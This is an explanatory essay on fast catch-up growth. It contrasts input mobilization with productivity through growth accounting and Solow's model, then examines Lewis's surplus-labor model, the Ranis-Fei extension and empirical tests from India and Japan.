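# Surplus labor and input mobilization as sources of fast catch-up growth

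## What does it mean to say that growth comes from inputs and not from productivity?

Catch-up growth is fast growth in an economy that starts far below the income and technology of the richest ones. Its best-known cases in the late twentieth century are Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Output per person in each of them grew by about 6 to 7% a year for a quarter of a century (Young 1994, *The Tyranny of Numbers*), a pace that doubles income every ten to twelve years. The average Korean of 1990 was 638% richer than his or her parents had been in 1960, while the average person outside Asia was 72% richer (Sarel 1995, *Growth in East Asia*).

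Economists disagree about why these four economies grew so fast. Sarel, surveying the literature, found far more explanations than cases of such growth. One explanation is input mobilization, which means raising output by using more labor, schooling and capital, without producing more from each unit of them. The rival explanation is productivity, meaning that these economies learned to get more out of each worker and each machine. In all four, a larger share of the population went to work and schooling spread, and investment took a growing share of output everywhere except Hong Kong. Some of the new factory workers may have been surplus labor, which means workers whom employers can hire away from their present work at a roughly constant wage, with little or no loss of output there. W. Arthur Lewis based his 1954 model of growth on such workers.

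### Splitting growth into parts

Economists usually draw the distinction with a production function, a formula for the output an economy can produce from given inputs. The simplest versions have two inputs: labor (L), counted in workers or hours, and capital (K), the stock of machines, buildings and roads. A common form is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output and α is a number between 0 and 1, often set at about one-third. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. Better technology or management raises A, but extra equipment does not. Krugman's 1994 essay *The Myth of Asia's Miracle*, which brought this debate to a wide public, illustrates the difference with a man who digs a ditch faster with a bulldozer than another man does with a shovel, because he has more capital and not because he is more efficient.

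If both labor and capital double in this formula, output doubles. If capital alone doubles, with α at one-third, output rises by 26%. A second doubling raises output by another 26% but takes twice as many new machines, so each new machine adds, on average, roughly 63% as much output as those in the first batch. This pattern, in which each additional unit of an input adds less output when the other inputs stay fixed, is called diminishing returns.

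Growth accounting splits output growth into the parts attributed to labor, to capital and to a remainder. The derivation is short. Call the extra output from one more unit of capital MPK, and from one more unit of labor MPL. Over a short period, output changes by

ΔY = MPK × ΔK + MPL × ΔL + the gain from higher TFP

Dividing through by Y turns everything into growth rates:

ΔY/Y = (MPK × K/Y) × ΔK/K + (MPL × L/Y) × ΔL/L + ΔA/A

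Nobody observes MPK and MPL directly. Robert Solow's contribution, in 1957, was to read them off from prices. If competing firms hire until the last worker adds exactly what that worker costs, the wage equals MPL, and the term MPL × L/Y is simply the wage bill as a fraction of output, the labor share. The same reasoning gives the capital share. So:

**output growth = capital share × capital growth + labor share × labor growth + TFP growth**

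The main assumptions needed to divide growth between inputs and productivity are that doubling all inputs doubles output and that each input is paid the value of what one more unit of it would add to output (Hulten 2009, *Growth Accounting*).

In a hypothetical economy, output grows 8% a year, capital 12% and labor 3%, and capital's share of income is one-third. Capital contributes 4 points of growth (a third of 12) and labor 2 points (two-thirds of 3), which leaves 2 points for total factor productivity (TFP). Inputs therefore account for three-quarters of the growth. In the same economy, output per worker grows 5% and capital per worker 9%. This rise in capital per worker, called capital deepening, contributes 3 points, and TFP again contributes 2. TFP's share is now 40% instead of 25%, because the same 2 points are divided by 5 rather than 8. Anyone comparing two studies has to check whether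 each one decomposes growth in total output or in output per worker.

Economists calculate TFP growth by subtraction, so any error in the rest of the equation ends up in it. If the capital share in the invented economy is one-half instead of one-third, TFP growth drops from 2% to 0.5%. Hulten recalls that Moses Abramovitz called the remainder "a measure of our ignorance". The remainder also depends on how finely economists measure the inputs. If a graduate earns twice what an unschooled worker earns, economists usually count the graduate as two workers, which moves the gains from schooling out of TFP and into labor.

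The movement of surplus labor that Lewis described can count as either productivity growth or input growth, depending on what the account covers. When a farmhand moves to a factory, the number of workers in the country stays the same, so the whole gain in output shows up as TFP growth in a simple national account. In an account that leaves out farming, as Young's does for South Korea and Taiwan, the same person appears as additional labor.

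Solow's first results were for the United States, and they shaped expectations for other countries. American output per hour doubled between 1909 and 1949, and Solow attributed seven-eighths of the rise to technical change in a broad sense and only one-eighth to capital deepening. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Growth Theory and After*, Solow (1987) said he had expected capital to play a larger role. An account in which a fast-growing economy showed little TFP growth therefore looked very strange.

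### Why investment alone cannot keep growth going

Earlier growth models, by Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar, treated the ratio of capital to output as fixed by technology. They implied that a country with labor to spare could double its growth rate by doubling its saving rate. Solow found this implausible. In *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956), he kept the other assumptions but let firms vary the amount of capital each worker uses, and doubling the saving rate no longer doubled the growth rate.

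Suppose a country has a fixed number of workers and its technology does not improve. Each worker has $40,000 of capital and produces $10,000 a year. To keep the arithmetic easy, let the capital share be one-half, so that output rises with the square root of capital. Five percent of the capital wears out each year, which is $2,000 per worker. The country invests 20% of its output, which is also $2,000 per worker. Investment therefore only replaces the capital that wears out, and output does not grow.

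The country then raises its investment rate to 40%. In the first year it invests $4,000 per worker, of which $2,000 replaces worn-out equipment and $2,000 adds to the capital stock. Capital grows 5% and output about 2.5%. When output reaches $15,000, capital is $90,000. Investment is now $6,000, but $4,500 of it replaces worn-out equipment, and output growth has fallen to about 0.8%. When output reaches $20,000, capital is $160,000 and the whole $8,000 of annual investment goes to replacing worn-out equipment, so growth is back at zero.

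Output per worker has doubled, and it stays doubled as long as the country keeps investing 40%. This is a level effect, a one-time rise in output that lifts growth only while it is under way. In Solow's model, the long-run growth rate of output per worker depends only on technical progress, not on the investment rate.

A one-time gain can take decades. In the example, output takes about 28 years to cover the first half of the distance from $10,000 to $20,000, so a quarter of a century of growth does not prove that the growth will last.

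Wear and tear brings growth to a complete stop here, but growth would slow even without it. Krugman works through a case with no wear. Each worker starts with $10,000 of equipment and produces $10,000, new capital earns 40%, and the country invests a fifth of its output. Output grows 8% in the first year. Once capital per worker has doubled, output per worker is only $14,000, new capital earns perhaps 25 or 30%, and growth has slowed to 5 or 6%.

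Solow found an exception. If the extra output from additional capital falls but levels off high enough, and the country saves enough, capital and output per worker rise without limit. The Cobb-Douglas function rules this out because its return on additional capital keeps falling toward zero. We can't tell from the algebra whether a real economy must behave this way, because that depends on its technology.

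### Changes that can happen only once

Output per person equals output per worker multiplied by the share of people who work. A rise in that share therefore lifts income per person even if no worker produces more than before. In Singapore, according to Krugman's figures, the employed share of the population rose from 27% in 1966 to 51% in 1990. That rise alone added about 2.6 percentage points a year to growth in output per person, which totaled 6.6% a year. This source of growth is limited, because another 25 years at the same pace would have put the whole population to work.

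Schooling also has a limit, though a less strict one. More than half of Singapore's workers had no formal education in 1966, and by 1990 two-thirds had finished secondary school. Another increase that large was unlikely because, as Krugman pointed out, most of the next generation would probably not earn doctorates.

Investment in Singapore rose from 11% of output to more than 40%, but growth from this source is limited in two ways. The investment share cannot keep rising, because people have to consume something. Even if the share stays high, capital does not keep growing at the same rate. The growth rate of capital is the investment share divided by the ratio of capital to output, minus the rate of depreciation. Heavy investment raises that ratio, from 4 to 8 in the example above, so investing the same 40% of output adds a smaller and smaller percentage to the capital stock.

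### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on East Asia often treat three claims as one: that inputs account for most of the region's growth, that inputs caused it, and that growth of this kind must end. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the other two without contradiction.

Economists use national accounts, censuses and wage surveys to measure whether inputs account for most of the growth. They disagree about the size of the capital stock, the capital share and which years to use. Young found that TFP growth in the four economies was not unusual compared with that in rich and Latin American countries. Barro (1998) writes in *Notes on Growth Accounting* that such low estimates surprised many economists.

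Some critics reject growth accounting altogether. Felipe and McCombie (2024), in *The Aggregate Production Function and Solow’s “Three Denials”*, argue that three old objections to a production function for an entire economy were never answered. The first is that capital consists of unlike machines. Statisticians can add them up only by their money value, which depends on the rate of profit that the theory was meant to explain. The second is that the production functions of individual firms do not in general add up to one for the nation. The third is that output equals wages plus profits by definition, so the accounting equation may hold as a bookkeeping identity without measuring technology.

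Barro's algebra supports that last objection. Starting only from the identity between output and incomes, with no assumption about technology, he shows that measured TFP growth equals the average growth of wages and of the return on capital, weighted by the income shares of labor and capital. This is a good reason not to treat TFP as a direct measure of technology. It is a weaker reason for discarding the estimates, because TFP growth near zero still means that pay for a given kind of work and the return on a given machine, taken together, hardly rose. Solow asked for about that much, a "qualitative truth" and some guide to orders of magnitude.

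Bosworth and Collins (2003) point out that when capital and productivity both rise quickly, growth accounting cannot show which led to the other. Better technology raises the expected return on investment, so firms invest more. In Solow's model, if an economy in long-run balance has TFP growth of 2% a year and a capital share of one-third, output per worker and capital per worker both grow 3% a year. Growth accounting attributes one of those three percentage points to capital, but all three would eventually disappear if technology stood still. Hulten describes a correction that divides TFP growth by the labor share (2 divided by two-thirds gives back the full 3). But the correction assumes that technology drives investment, which is the point in dispute. Evidence that inputs caused the growth has to come from outside the accounts, for example from whether investment rose before growth did.

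Growth that comes from inputs must eventually end, partly because the share of people who work and the share of output invested cannot rise forever. How soon and how sharply it ends depends on how fast returns diminish, which has to be judged from what happened afterwards. A slowdown is still weak evidence that inputs drove the boom, because productivity gains can also be one-time changes. Krugman guessed that part of China's gain in efficiency after 1978 was a recovery from the chaos of Mao Zedong's last years. A country that catches up by copying foreign methods will also slow down as it runs short of methods to copy.

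How soon diminishing returns set in also depends on the supply of labor. Returns diminish because investment adds machines but not workers. As Solow's 1956 article notes, in its model "capital cannot be used to produce labor". If employers can instead draw on a reserve of workers at a constant wage, they can hire an operator for each new machine, and capital per worker need not rise. Investment can then keep earning the same return until the reserve runs out.

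## How does surplus labor produce fast growth in Lewis's model?

In *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), Lewis wrote that the central problem in the theory of development is to explain how a country goes from saving and investing 4 or 5% of its income to saving 12 to 15%. Models with a fixed number of workers didn't explain this. In those models, investment makes labor scarcer relative to capital, so wages rise along with profits and there is no obvious reason for the saving rate to rise. Lewis (1984), in *Development Economics in the 1950s*, recalled realizing in Bangkok in August 1952 that he could solve the problem by dropping the assumption of a fixed labor supply. If employers can hire as many people as they like at the same wage, the gains from expansion go to profit, which firms reinvest.

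Lewis thought his model suited Egypt, India and Jamaica, but not the parts of Africa and Latin America that were short of male workers.

### Who the surplus workers are

Lewis divided an economy into two sectors. The capitalist sector uses reproducible capital, such as machines and buildings, and pays the owners for its use. The subsistence sector is everything else, and its output per worker is lower because people work with almost no capital. Either sector can include farming or industry, in town or country. A plantation and a state-owned factory both belong to the capitalist sector, while a porter at a city railway station belongs to the subsistence sector.

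Lewis counts small farmers among the possible recruits because their plots are often so small that if some of the family left, the rest could grow just as much by working harder. He also includes casual workers such as dockers, porters and jobbing gardeners, whose numbers could often be halved without any loss of output, and market traders who make only a few sales a day. Custom also obliges well-off people to keep servants (16% of the population of Barbados was in domestic service) and firms to keep messengers who have little to do.

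Women who work at home are another source. In 1939 Lancashire had 52 women in paid work for every 100 men and South Wales had 15, and Lewis attributed the difference to the jobs available. The last source is population growth. Development lowers the death rate from about 40 per thousand to about 12, and the birth rate falls later, if at all. When the population grew 3% a year, employers were unlikely to run short of workers. In his 1984 retrospect, Lewis named population growth as the most important source, although critics had concentrated on the farmers.

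All this applies to unskilled labor only.

### What sets the wage

On a hypothetical family farm, five adults produce £500 a year and consume £100 each. The fifth adult adds only £20, because the other four could do nearly all the work. That person would earn about £20 in a competitive labor market, but gets an equal share of £100 on the farm and will not leave for less. The wage an outside employer has to pay therefore depends on the farm's average product, not on what the last worker adds.

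Where farmers rent their land, the rent may rise until they keep only what custom regards as a bare living. Lewis did not think it mattered much which of the two sets the figure. Either way, earnings in the subsistence sector set a floor for wages in the capitalist sector. Actual wages were usually 30% or more above that floor. Part of the gap covered higher rents and transport costs in towns. The rest might reflect unpleasant factory discipline, the greater usefulness of experienced workers, or the higher standard of living town workers had come to expect. In the example, the wage is £130.

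This link gives plantation owners and other employers a reason to keep peasants poor, since better seeds for the peasants would raise plantation wages. Lewis accused every imperial power in Africa of impoverishing the subsistence economy by taking land, demanding forced labor or imposing taxes that drove people into paid work.

Lewis's model requires that, at the going wage, more people want jobs than employers wish to hire. Many readers thought it depended on farm workers who add nothing to output, but Lewis had written that this was not of fundamental importance. If the fifth adult on the farm, who adds £20 there, takes a factory job and adds £200, the country's output rises by £180. Lewis restated the point for his critics in 1972, writing that the old sector may lose some output provided the new one gains more (quoted in Kirkpatrick and Barrientos 2004, *The Lewis Model After Fifty Years*).

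Lewis also distinguished what an extra hour of work adds to output from what an extra worker adds. In 1968 he wrote that an hour of farm work always produces something, but that he still believed about a tenth of the unskilled workers outside the capitalist sector in India or Egypt could leave without a significant loss of output (quoted in *The Lewis Model*, Gollin 2014). Both can be true if those who stay work longer hours, as *On the Shoulders of W. Arthur Lewis* (Hu 2014) explains.

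### How reinvested profit draws in workers

A factory owner with a given amount of equipment hires people until the last one adds just £130 of output, which is the wage. The people hired before that one add more than they cost, and the difference is the owner's profit. The owner spends part of the profit and buys equipment with the rest. The new equipment raises what an additional worker can add, so the owner hires more people, still at £130. This increases profit and the next year's investment, and the process repeats as long as more people are willing to work for that wage.

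Lewis believed that almost nobody except business owners saves for productive investment, so national saving rises as profits grow from a small share of national income to a large one, even if no one becomes thriftier. He doubted that wage and salary earners anywhere saved as much as 3% of national income, except possibly in Japan, and he thought that landlords, though rich, spent their rents. He argued that poor countries save little because their capitalist sector is small, not because their people are poor. Gollin considers this account of saving one of the weaker parts of the theory, since later research on saving does not support the idea that only capitalists invest productively.

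Capital also has to go on earning a good return. Thomas Malthus had put this problem to David Ricardo early in the nineteenth century: if capitalists keep adding capital, surely the rate of profit must fall until investing is no longer worthwhile. Ricardo replied that with unlimited labor they can always find workers for the new capital. The Cobb-Douglas function from the previous section shows why he was right. When employers pay workers what the last one adds,

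wage = (1 − α) × A × (K/L)^α

profit rate = α × A × (K/L)^(α − 1)

If the wage and A stay the same, the first equation allows only one value of K/L, the amount of capital per worker. The second equation then gives only one profit rate. Firms use new capital to equip new workers and do not pile it onto the existing ones, so diminishing returns never set in. The capital stock grows at a steady rate:

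**growth rate of capital = share of profit saved × profit rate**

In Lewis's illustration, £100 of capital earns £20 a year and capitalists save £10 of it. At that rate capital grows 10% a year and doubles in a little over seven years. Better technology speeds this up because the wage is fixed, so the whole gain goes to profit.

### A numerical example

Suppose a country has 1,000 workers and its technology does not change. A worker in the subsistence sector produces and earns £100 a year. A worker in the capitalist sector uses £650 of equipment, produces £260 a year after wear and tear, and earns £130. That leaves £130 of profit, which is 20% of capital, as in Lewis's illustration. Capitalists save half of their profit. Suppose also, to be cautious, that subsistence output falls by the full £100 for each worker who leaves.

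At the start, 80 people work in the capitalist sector. Their employers make £10,400 in profit and save £5,200, which buys equipment for eight more workers. Those eight produce £2,080 in their new jobs, compared with £800 in their old ones, so national income rises by £1,280. The next year, 88 workers generate £11,440 in profit, and employers save £5,720, enough to equip almost nine more workers.

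| Year | Workers in the capitalist sector | National income | Profit as a share of income | Saving as a share of income | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | £112,800 | 9% | 4.6% | 1.1% |
| 7 | 156 | £124,900 | 16% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| 14 | 304 | £148,600 | 27% | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 21 | 592 | £194,700 | 40% | 19.8% | 4.9% |
| 26 | 953 | £252,600 | 49% | 24.5% | 5.4% |

Saving rises from under 5% of income to more than 13% in fourteen years, even though capitalists save half their profit throughout and workers save nothing. Lewis set out to explain this kind of rise. Growth also speeds up, because the capitalist sector grows 10% a year and makes up a growing share of the economy. In the Solow example, growth slowed from the first year because capital per worker kept rising.

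In year 26 only 47 people remain outside the capitalist sector, and that year's saving would be enough to equip 95, so the surplus runs out. From then on employers compete for the same 1,000 workers, the wage rises, and extra capital gives each worker more equipment. By year 35 capital per worker has doubled to about £1,300 and the wage has risen to £184, while the profit rate has fallen to 14% and growth to about 3.5%. The Lewis turning point is the stage at which surplus labor runs out and wages in the capitalist sector start to rise steadily.

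Moving everyone into the capitalist sector raises income to 2.3 times its starting level. This is a one-time rise in the level of income, and saving more makes it happen sooner but doesn't make it larger. If capitalists save half their profit, income grows about 3% a year on average over the 26 years, half the pace of South Korea or Taiwan. If they saved all of it, income would grow about 6% a year on average and the surplus labor would run out after 14 years.

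Without the reserve of labor, the same investment would have achieved much less. Giving the original 80 workers 12.5 times as much capital would have cut the profit rate from 20% to under 6%.

### Why Lewis did not separate capital from knowledge

In the numerical example, a growth accountant who looked only at the capitalist sector would find no TFP growth. One who looked at the whole country would attribute £1,040 of the first year's extra £1,280 to the new capital and the remaining £240 to TFP. That £240 is the wage premium of the eight people who changed jobs, at £30 each.

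Lewis saw no use in separating the growth of capital from the growth of technical knowledge, so he treated them as one phenomenon, in which he included the training of skilled workers. In practice, he wrote, products, materials and relative prices all change at once, so the same data yield any number of indexes of technical progress. New techniques also usually require new equipment, and within the capitalist sector, capital growth and technical progress both raise profit and employment.

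This sets him apart from Young and Krugman, who attach great importance to whether growth came from capital or from efficiency. A boom can follow Lewis's pattern with rapid technical progress or with none. TFP estimates for East Asia, whether low or high, are therefore not evidence for or against his model.

The share of profit in national income is a better test, because it should rise until the turning point. Gollin notes that Young found roughly constant income shares of labor and capital in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan between 1960 and 1990, and in China from 1978 to 1997. Gollin concludes that these economies look more like Solow's model with a growing workforce than like Lewis's. The test is weaker for South Korea and Taiwan, because Young's accounts leave out farming. In the example above, profit stays at half of the capitalist sector's output, and its share rises only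 in the country as a whole. But Lewis also expected technical progress to widen profit margins inside the capitalist sector. Where technology improved and the shares did not change, workers must have received part of the gain.

### What can stop the expansion early

Skilled workers may be scarce at any time. Lewis called this a "quasi-bottleneck", because capitalists or the government will train more people once there is money to employ them. He considered capital and natural resources the real bottlenecks. Lewis worried less than Ricardo had that scarce land would let landlords take a growing share of profits as rent, because farming methods had improved much faster than Ricardo expected.

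Surplus workers can partly make up for a lack of capital by building some of it with simple tools. Lewis's examples were roads, irrigation channels and nineteenth-century railway tunnels. A government or a bank can pay the builders with newly created money. Prices rise at first, because more people are buying the same quantity of goods, and ease once the new works begin to produce. Lewis had high hopes for this method in 1950, but he admitted in his retrospect that he ended the decade disillusioned, after seeing Latin American inflation that produced hardly any capital.

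Expansion can also stop before surplus labor runs out, if wages rise so far that capitalists consume all their remaining profit and invest nothing. Lewis gave four ways this could happen.

One upward pressure on wages comes from the way families share their income. If the fifth adult leaves the farm described earlier and output falls only from £500 to £480, the four who stay have £120 each. To keep the 30% gap, employers must now pay £156 instead of £130. The less output falls when someone leaves, the more wages must rise. Population growth can hide this effect by refilling the farms. The example in the table avoids it by assuming that each person who leaves reduces output by the average product.

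Town workers may also come to need more to live on, as they copy the habits of richer people or as trade unions press for higher pay. Lewis thought this was hard to achieve while labor was abundant.

The other two ways concern farming. If the capitalist sector grows no food, its expansion raises the demand for food and therefore food prices, so employers must give up more of their product to provide workers with the same standard of living. More productive farms would prevent this, but they also raise what people can earn by staying on the farm, which pushes up wages. Capitalists avoid both problems only if food prices fall faster than farm productivity rises, or if someone else takes the farmers' gain. Farm productivity in Japan doubled between 1880 and 1910, and landlords and the government took much of the increase through higher rents and taxes. The Soviet government did much the same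 to its collective farms.

If none of this happens, expansion continues until it has absorbed the surplus labor, which it can do even while the population grows. Lewis calculated that investing 3% of national income creates jobs for 1% more people, so a country that invests 12% can employ a workforce growing 4% a year. India's population was then growing about 1% a year. Lewis and his colleagues expected population growth in poor countries to average about 1.5%, and he later called this underestimate the biggest mistake development economists made in the 1950s.

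### Ranis and Fei's three phases

Lewis did not say exactly what happens on the farms as people leave. Ranis and Fei (1961) did so in *A Theory of Economic Development*, which treats the two sectors as industry and agriculture. Their version makes the steps precise, but Ghosh (2007), in *The metamorphosis of Lewis's dual economy model*, objects that it and later versions turned an open-ended analysis, in which many things could go wrong, into a closed system with one outcome.

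Imagine 1,000 farm workers who grow 1,000 bags of grain and eat one bag each. Custom keeps this "institutional wage" at one bag even when people leave. For the most crowded parts of Asia, Ranis and Fei supposed that 30% of farm workers were redundant, meaning that the harvest would be just as large without them. Their formula for farm output then gives these phases:

- **The first 300 people leave.** The harvest stays at 1,000 bags. The 700 who remain eat 700, which leaves one bag for each person who has gone to industry.
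- **The next 245 leave.** Each of them had been adding something to the harvest, though less than a bag. When 600 people remain on the farms they grow about 980 bags, and the 400 in industry have only 380 to share. Food becomes dearer and industrial wages begin to rise.
- **More people leave after that.** One more farm worker now adds a full bag or more. Landlords start to bid against factories for workers, and farm wages rise as well.

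The move from the first phase to the second is the "shortage point", where Ranis and Fei located the Lewis turning point. They called the move into the third phase the "commercialization point". Higher farm productivity delays the shortage point, when food runs short, but brings forward the commercialization point, when an extra farm worker produces as much as the wage. In this example, an 11% rise in farm productivity is enough to make the two points coincide, with 52% of the workforce in industry. Until then, industry can hire at a constant wage, provided investment in farming and in industry keep pace with each other.

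The turning point may never arrive if the population is growing, because industrial employment then has to grow faster than the population. Ranis and Fei calculated that under conditions like those of India and Pakistan, with the population growing 2.5% a year, industrial employment would have to grow almost 5% a year to reach the turning point in twenty years. With population growth of 1%, the required rate would be only about 3%.

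### When labor is scarce at home and cheap abroad

In the second half of his article, Lewis considered what capitalists would do when their country ran out of surplus labor but its neighbors still had plenty. They could encourage immigration or invest abroad. He wrote that the arrival of 100,000 Puerto Ricans a year would make no difference to American wages, but free immigration from India and China would pull them down toward the Asian level. Trade unions resist mass immigration for this reason and are slower to resist the export of capital, so investing abroad is easier. It also holds down wages at home, because the machines go to foreign workers.

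Lewis thought capital did not always flow to the countries with the cheapest labor. A new factory needs power, transport and suppliers, so it may earn more where others have already invested. Rich mineral deposits and fertile land also attract capital. Lewis used them to explain why most of the capital exported in the hundred years before he wrote had gone to the Americas and Australasia rather than to India or China.

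Foreign capital does not necessarily raise wages in the country that receives it. Sugar output per acre had roughly tripled in 75 years, yet sugar workers still went barefoot and lived in shacks. Their wage depended on what they could earn by growing food, which had hardly changed, so the benefit went to sugar buyers through lower prices. Wages also could not rise for long in just one tropical country, because capital would move to another that still had surplus labor. The turning point in one country therefore depends partly on how much surplus labor the others have left.

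According to Phenomenal World's *Against the Lewis Model* (2026), economists who looked for turning points in particular countries mostly ignored this part of Lewis's article. The essay also revives Karl Marx's argument, which Lewis had rejected, that firms replace workers with machines when wages rise, and that this recreates the surplus whether or not the population is growing. Lewis replied that capital accumulation had reduced the number of surplus workers in the past. The essay counters that the average pay of American production workers almost doubled between 1948 and 1979 and then rose only 11% in four decades. But those workers already had jobs in the capitalist sector, so their slow pay growth is better explained by bargaining power than by a reserve of people living on subsistence earnings outside it. The essay's evidence from Latin America is more relevant to Lewis's model. Industry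 there soon turned to methods that needed few workers, and many people who had lost their land ended up in casual work in the cities.

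## Did poor countries really have labor to spare?

Economists have used "surplus labor" to mean two different things. The strict claim, which follows Basu's definition in *A Theory of Surplus Labour*, is that some workers could leave their present work without reducing total output. The weak claim, which is all Lewis's model requires, is that employers can hire more workers without raising the wage. Evidence on harvests after people leave bears on the strict claim, and evidence on wages on the weak one.

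Either claim can be true without the other. On the five-adult farm of the previous section, one person's departure hardly reduces the harvest, so the strict claim nearly holds. The weak claim fails there because the four who stay have more to eat, so the next recruit must be paid more to leave. If instead every departure reduced the farm's output by £20 and many people were waiting to work for £130, only the weak claim would hold.

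Most of the direct tests come from India, where the question mattered for the government's development plans. Bhagwati and Chakravarty (1969) wrote in *Contributions to Indian Economic Analysis* that many Indian economists thought the existence of surplus labor was almost self-evident.

### Deaths from influenza as a test

The American economist Theodore Schultz doubted that poor countries had labor to spare. In 1964 he published a test based on the influenza epidemic of 1918–19, which suddenly killed many Indian workers but left land and equipment intact. If the farms had been overstaffed, the survivors could have cultivated as much land as before. Schultz found that the sown area fell in 1919–20 and concluded that there had been no surplus labor.

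He also estimated how much the loss of workers mattered, using the formula

Q = A × L^a

where Q is farm output, L is the number of workers and A is a constant. If a is zero, losing workers costs nothing. Schultz compared ten regions of India, with sown area standing in for output, and got a value of 0.349. At that value, losing 10% of the workers lowers output by about 3.6%. The figure was close to the 0.4 that some unpublished village studies had suggested, and to labor's 34% share of farm income in Punjab in 1947–48.

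When Amartya Sen redid the calculation in 1967, adding three regions that Schultz had left out and correcting errors in the labor force figures, the close match disappeared. This damaged Schultz's supporting argument more than his main one, since the strict claim fails at any value of a above zero. Another economist, Harwitz, calculated that if deaths and sown area had been unrelated, data like Schultz's would have turned up only one or two times in a hundred.

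The larger problem is that the epidemic was a flawed experiment. It may have weakened survivors, and it had not quite ended by 1919–20. Shakuntala Mehra split that farming year into its two harvests and found no significant decline in the first one after the epidemic. The decline came in the later harvest, which normally varies widely from year to year. Bhagwati and Chakravarty thought Schultz's conclusion therefore carried no weight. They would have preferred a careful study of the Second World War, when the army recruited heavily in parts of Punjab. Unpublished work by Manmohan Singh had found that recruitment had no apparent effect on farm output there, although mechanization and better prices might have hidden one.

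Sen also objected that influenza kills indiscriminately, while migrants may come mainly from crowded farms. Suppose a farm with five adults could produce as much with four, and one adult works the farm next door alone. Output doesn't fall if one of the five moves to a city, but the neighbor's farm may lie idle if influenza kills the neighbor. Bhagwati and Chakravarty rejected this objection because they were asking whether additional labor was worth anything to the economy as a whole, which a spare worker on one isolated farm can't show. The objection is stronger against Schultz if the question is Lewis's, about the people who would actually take factory jobs.

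Even taken at face value, Schultz's estimate does little to weaken Lewis's argument. In the formula above, one more worker adds a times the average output per worker, or about 35% of the average when a is 0.349. On Lewis's family farm, the fifth adult adds 20% of the average. A relative who eats a full share of the harvest but adds only about a third of a share is still the kind of recruit Lewis had in mind.

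In a later study of the epidemic, *Demographic Shocks and Women's Labor Market Participation*, Fenske, Gupta and Yuan found that more women were working in 1921 in the districts with the most influenza deaths, mainly in services, but that the increase had disappeared by 1931. They also found suggestive evidence that wages had risen and that widows had needed the income. Lewis had counted women at home as part of the labor reserve, so their taking jobs fits his account, but a rise in wages does not. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2021) list a 2016 study of the epidemic by Dave Donaldson and Daniel Keniston among those in which labor markets adjusted robustly to a shock. Such adjustment is evidence against permanent slack in the labor market.

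### Counting the hours

A more direct method is to go to a village, add up the work its crops require in each season, and compare that with the work its people could do. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, another early proponent of surplus labor, pioneered this approach. A study of Bihar in 1957–58 applied it to men, allowed for the busiest weeks of the year, and estimated the surplus at 8.6% of the labor force in the north of the state and 19.8% in the south.

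Surplus labor is hard to measure because researchers must decide how much work people could do. The Bihar study allowed for festivals and for the heat in May, which it said limited field work to six hours a day. Mehra treated the hours worked on large farms with hired labor as normal, and found a significant surplus in several states, but not in Gujarat, Maharashtra or Andhra Pradesh. Any such estimate assumes that when some workers leave, those who remain will work normal hours. If they prefer more leisure, output will fall.

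The slack also varies by season. *Surplus Labour in Crop Production*, a study of villages in several farming regions of India, found that growing crops used only 8 to 28% of the available labor. In some cases, though, the crops needed more labor at certain times of year than the village had. Workers who have little to do for most of the year may therefore still be needed at harvest.

How many workers a country can spare also depends on how it farms. Foster and Rosenzweig estimated in *Is There Surplus Labor in Rural India?* (2010) that over 20% of India's farm labor force would be surplus if no farm were smaller than 20 acres. Larger farms in their data used more machinery and fewer workers per acre. But the surplus workers become available only after farms merge and mechanize, so this is a weaker kind of surplus than the one Lewis described, in which people can leave the existing farms.

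### A rival model and Japan

In the 1960s, Dale Jorgenson built a model of a two-sector economy without surplus labor. In his model, every farm worker adds to the harvest, so industry can take workers only after farm productivity has risen enough for farms to produce more food than the farmers need. Industrial wages rise throughout development rather than only after a turning point.

Jorgenson tested the two models on Japan's early industrialization, using the same wage equation as in the previous section. In terms of output per worker, it is

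wage = (1 − α) × Y/L

so a constant wage requires constant output per worker. Industrial output can then grow no faster than industrial employment. In Japan it grew faster, and Jorgenson concluded that the model without surplus labor fitted better.

This conclusion depends heavily on the formula, which fixes labor's share of output at 1 − α. Lewis expected that share to fall as technology improved. In the previous section's example, a worker produces £260 and earns £130. If better methods raised output to £300 and the wage stayed at £130, labor's share would drop from 50% to 43%. Rising output per worker is therefore compatible with his model. A rising real wage for unskilled workers would be much harder to reconcile with it, so testing the model requires evidence on wages.

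### Hiring away a quarter of the men

Breza and colleagues obtained such evidence by deliberately creating a labor shortage. Between 2014 and 2018 they worked in 60 villages in the Indian state of Odisha, where men commonly do casual jobs that last one to three days. They offered two to four weeks of indoor manufacturing work outside the village, within daily commuting distance. The pay at least matched the going wage, and 42% of potential workers signed up.

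The researchers paired the villages and randomly chose one in each pair for heavy hiring. In those villages they hired an average of 24% of the men in the casual labor force, and in each of the others they hired between one and five men. They chose workers at random from those who had signed up, so the men left behind were comparable in the two groups of villages.

In their example, ten men want work at the going wage and there are five jobs. If four of the men go elsewhere, six remain for the same five jobs. The wage stays the same, farmers still employ five men, and the share of men with work rises from 50% to 83%. If everyone who wanted a job had already had one, employers would have had to compete for the men who remained, so wages would have risen and employers would have hired fewer people.

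Both patterns turned up, at different times of the year. The researchers called months with below-median employment lean and the others semi-peak.

| Effect of the outside hiring | Lean months | Semi-peak months |
|---|---|---|
| Daily wage in the village | No detectable change | Up 5.0% |
| Share of days in paid local work, men who signed up but stayed | Up 5.4 points, from 14.5% | No detectable change |
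| Share of days in paid local work, all men in the labor force | No detectable change | Down 4.2 points, from 19.5% |
| Local paid work lost for each day of outside work | None detectable | 0.28 days |

In lean months, when a quarter of the men left, others took their places at the same wage, so at least a quarter of the labor supply had been unable to find paid work. In semi-peak months, wages rose within about a week of the departures. Employers also became more likely to look for workers outside the village, which they had seldom done before.

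Much of the spare labor in the lean season was hard to see because the men were not idle. Most had a plot of land or a small business, such as selling vegetables or firewood. When paid jobs opened up, the men who had stayed behind cut their days of self-employment by about 24%, although this estimate is rather imprecise. Farmers with little land per family member cut the time on their own fields by 64%. Official surveys count people as unemployed if they wanted work and found none. Unemployment measured this way showed no detectable fall, since someone selling firewood that day does not count as unemployed. This may partly explain why decades of surveys did not settle the argument.

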